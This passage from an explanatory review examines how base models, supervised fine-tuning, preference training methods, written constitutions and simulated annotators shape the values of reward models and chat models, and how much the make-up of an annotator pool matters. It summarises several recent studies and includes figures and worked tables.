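Because a reward model is usually an adapted language model, its scores can reflect text it learned from before any annotator judged an answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

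The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". Earlier work compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version forms of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any preference training.

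They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between either family and a third, Alibaba's Qwen.

The experiments on rebalancing PRISM used fewer pairs than that, so they may have left many of the starting model's values unchanged, whoever the annotators were.

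Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, compared the starting model with the feedback data directly. Their test concerned white lies. For example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses what a speaker would tell the baker. The researchers fitted the choices to a formula from cognitive science:

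total value of a remark = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression

The last term is the value of seeming to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The weights, ω, show how much each aim counts.

One experiment combined two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two training methods. Models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, put more weight on information than models trained on Anthropic's human judgements, which raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did in every combination, so the choice of dataset did not remove the difference between them.

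This is good evidence that the starting model matters, but it doesn't show how two human pools would compare, because the datasets also contain different prompts and answers. In half the runs, the same ready-made reward model scored the answers for both datasets, which probably made the datasets' effects more alike.

### Example conversations and preference pairs

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the stages changed models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

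Fine-tuning often changed the answers early and by a lot. On immigration, one set of examples meant to teach instruction-following raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Another such set barely changed that share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Neither set was meant to teach the model views on immigration.

Preference training on two standard datasets usually did less. In the paper's UltraFeedback breakdown of three topics, DPO moved no category by more than 13 points. The paper calls such changes minimal, although two other methods raised the supportive share on climate change by 20 and 27 points. In most preference pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in style.

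The researchers therefore created a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. When the supportive answer was always marked as preferred, DPO raised the share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 percentage points. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, left that share unchanged on the same data. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty prevented a shift. Weakening it allowed larger shifts.

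This experiment imitates a unanimous pool, so it gives roughly an upper limit on the pool's influence. It shows that preference data can change a model's stance on a contested subject, but also that a developer can cancel the effect with a single training setting, regardless of who is in the pool.

### Whose judgements do reward models match?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM to measure how often nine finished reward models ranked two answers in the same order as the participant had. For each of nine characteristics, they reported the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. Across the nine models, that gap was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location and 1 to 6 for gender.

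Measuring the gap between the extreme groups favours characteristics with many small groups, since chance alone will put some of them far from the average. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so the models were not tested on the same prompts for every group. Still, two reward models built on the same Mistral model had gaps of 15 and 10 points for religion. The researchers attribute such differences to the preference data. They suggest that an uneven pool of annotators explains the gaps, but they did not know who had annotated the data.

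In *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), the match between reward models and people's opinions depended more on the model than on the group of people. The study turned seven models' scores for survey answers into percentages and compared these with people's responses. On PRISM, the match with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. On American opinion surveys, however, the models tended to match the same groups best (an average rank correlation of 0.67), namely people from the South and people with less formal education.

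That agreement could come from similar pretraining text, but three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, and may also have shared preference data. The method may also favour groups whose opinions are evenly spread, because a model whose scores barely differ will produce evenly spread percentages. Most of the results date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

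Lai, Urbinati and colleagues argue in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) that a group's share of a pool does not predict how closely models match that group's judgements. They asked four small Llama and Qwen models to rate harmful comments. The title refers to ratings that a model gave but no human annotator did. They used these ratings to build a numerical profile of each model, then compared it with profiles of the annotators in a dataset on offensiveness.

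The largest of the ten groups examined was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. If the models were equally close to every group, about 25% of each group would be among the quarter of annotators closest to the models. For these men the figure was about 21% to 22%, the lowest of any group, while for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania it was 28% to 29%.

The pattern was consistent only when the models' profiles came from three other datasets. When the profiles came from the offensiveness data, the men were the group furthest from two of the four models, and one model was closer to them than average. A figure of 21% or 22% is only about six fewer men than expected, which could easily be chance. All four models were compared with the same annotators, so their agreement does little to rule out chance.

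More importantly, the researchers did not train the models on this pool, so its make-up could not have influenced them. The result therefore cannot show that recruiting more people from a group is ineffective. It does illustrate that a model can be far from a group's judgements before the developer collects any of them, and that the developer would then need enough data to change that.

### Written principles and AI judges

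Some developers now use a constitution in place of many human judgements, and Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses its principles to critique and revise its own answers during training, so training does not rely solely on human feedback. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company also uses the document to generate training data and rank answers.

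Principles can enter training even earlier. Researchers at Anthropic have experimented with training a base model on documents that other models wrote, including stories and texts about who Claude is. A short second stage then teaches the model the chat format. Annotators don't compare answers in either stage.

In such a system, the people who write the document have much of the influence that annotators would otherwise have. If the developer consults the public, as in the experiment that produced the 75-clause constitution, it still has to choose which characteristics of the participants should match the population. The constitution also needs a judge to apply it. Azar notes that Anthropic's new version moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles but keeps some absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons. A judge's own outlook can affect how it applies a principle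 such as fairness much more than how it applies a ban.

### Simulated annotators

A developer could try to make an AI judge more representative by telling it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman with a degree. As with a human pool, the developer then has to decide which characteristics to specify and how many simulated people of each kind to include.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether such descriptions work. They compared 23 language models with 971 people who had rated the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of texts. For each group, they scored from 0 to 1 how closely a model's distribution of ratings matched the group's.

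Without a description, the models were closest overall to White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to men and women. Among models trained to follow instructions, adding a description had almost no effect on average, but it brought the models slightly closer to White annotators and to men, and moved them away from Black and Asian annotators and from women.

The harm was greatest for offensiveness. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the average of all annotators, and how far the description moved the instruction-trained models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

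| Group | Actual difference | Shift from the description |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated a real difference in Black annotators' offensiveness ratings and produced a difference for women that was absent from the human ratings. Weighting a simulated pool by sex would therefore change its ratings, while weighting the human pool by sex would change almost nothing. A designer who used the simulation to choose stratification variables would wrongly conclude that sex was important.

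Descriptions did help models that had not been trained to follow instructions, whichever group was described. But some of the gains came from correcting a general error. For example, the models' politeness ratings started out too low for everybody, so a description that raised them improved the match even when the group it named tended to give lower ratings than other groups.

The tests covered three kinds of English text, with about six ratings per text, so the figures for small groups are noisy. The tests included only gender, age, race and education, so they can't show whether describing someone's religion or politics would work better. Elle tested reward models with descriptions that included both and found very little improvement.

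### A minor influence or a decisive one?

One reading of this evidence is that the pool is a minor influence. The starting model, the example conversations and the training method can each change a model's behaviour by more than the differences Ali and colleagues measured between annotator groups. Standard preference pairs often involve little disagreement about values, so the choice of annotators matters less, and written principles may determine how the model handles the most sensitive cases before anyone compares two answers.

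The other reading is that an average over many prompts can hide the pool's effect. The pool could decide the outcome on contested questions that the principles leave open, if the answers differ on the disputed point and the training push is strong enough. The earlier formula for the ideal end point of training shows how both readings can be true. The table applies it to two starting models and two pools, with the same weak (β = 1) and strong (β = 10) pushes as before.

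| Starting model gives answer 1 | Pool prefers answer 1 | Output, weak push | Output, strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 17% | 3% |
| 20% | 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 80% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| 80% | 55% | 83% | 97% |

With a weak push, replacing the starting model changes the output by about 60 percentage points, compared with about 6 for replacing the pool. With a strong push, the ten-point difference between the pools is enough to reverse either starting model's usual answer.

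The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the pool's preferences exactly. Christian and colleagues give reason to doubt this when there are few preference pairs. A direct test would train several starting models on judgements from several pools, then compare how much the results on contested prompts vary with the starting model and with the pool. Ali and colleagues' experiment already uses much of this design, but a fuller test would need to cover topics besides gender, such as religion and assisted dying, where different variables might matter.
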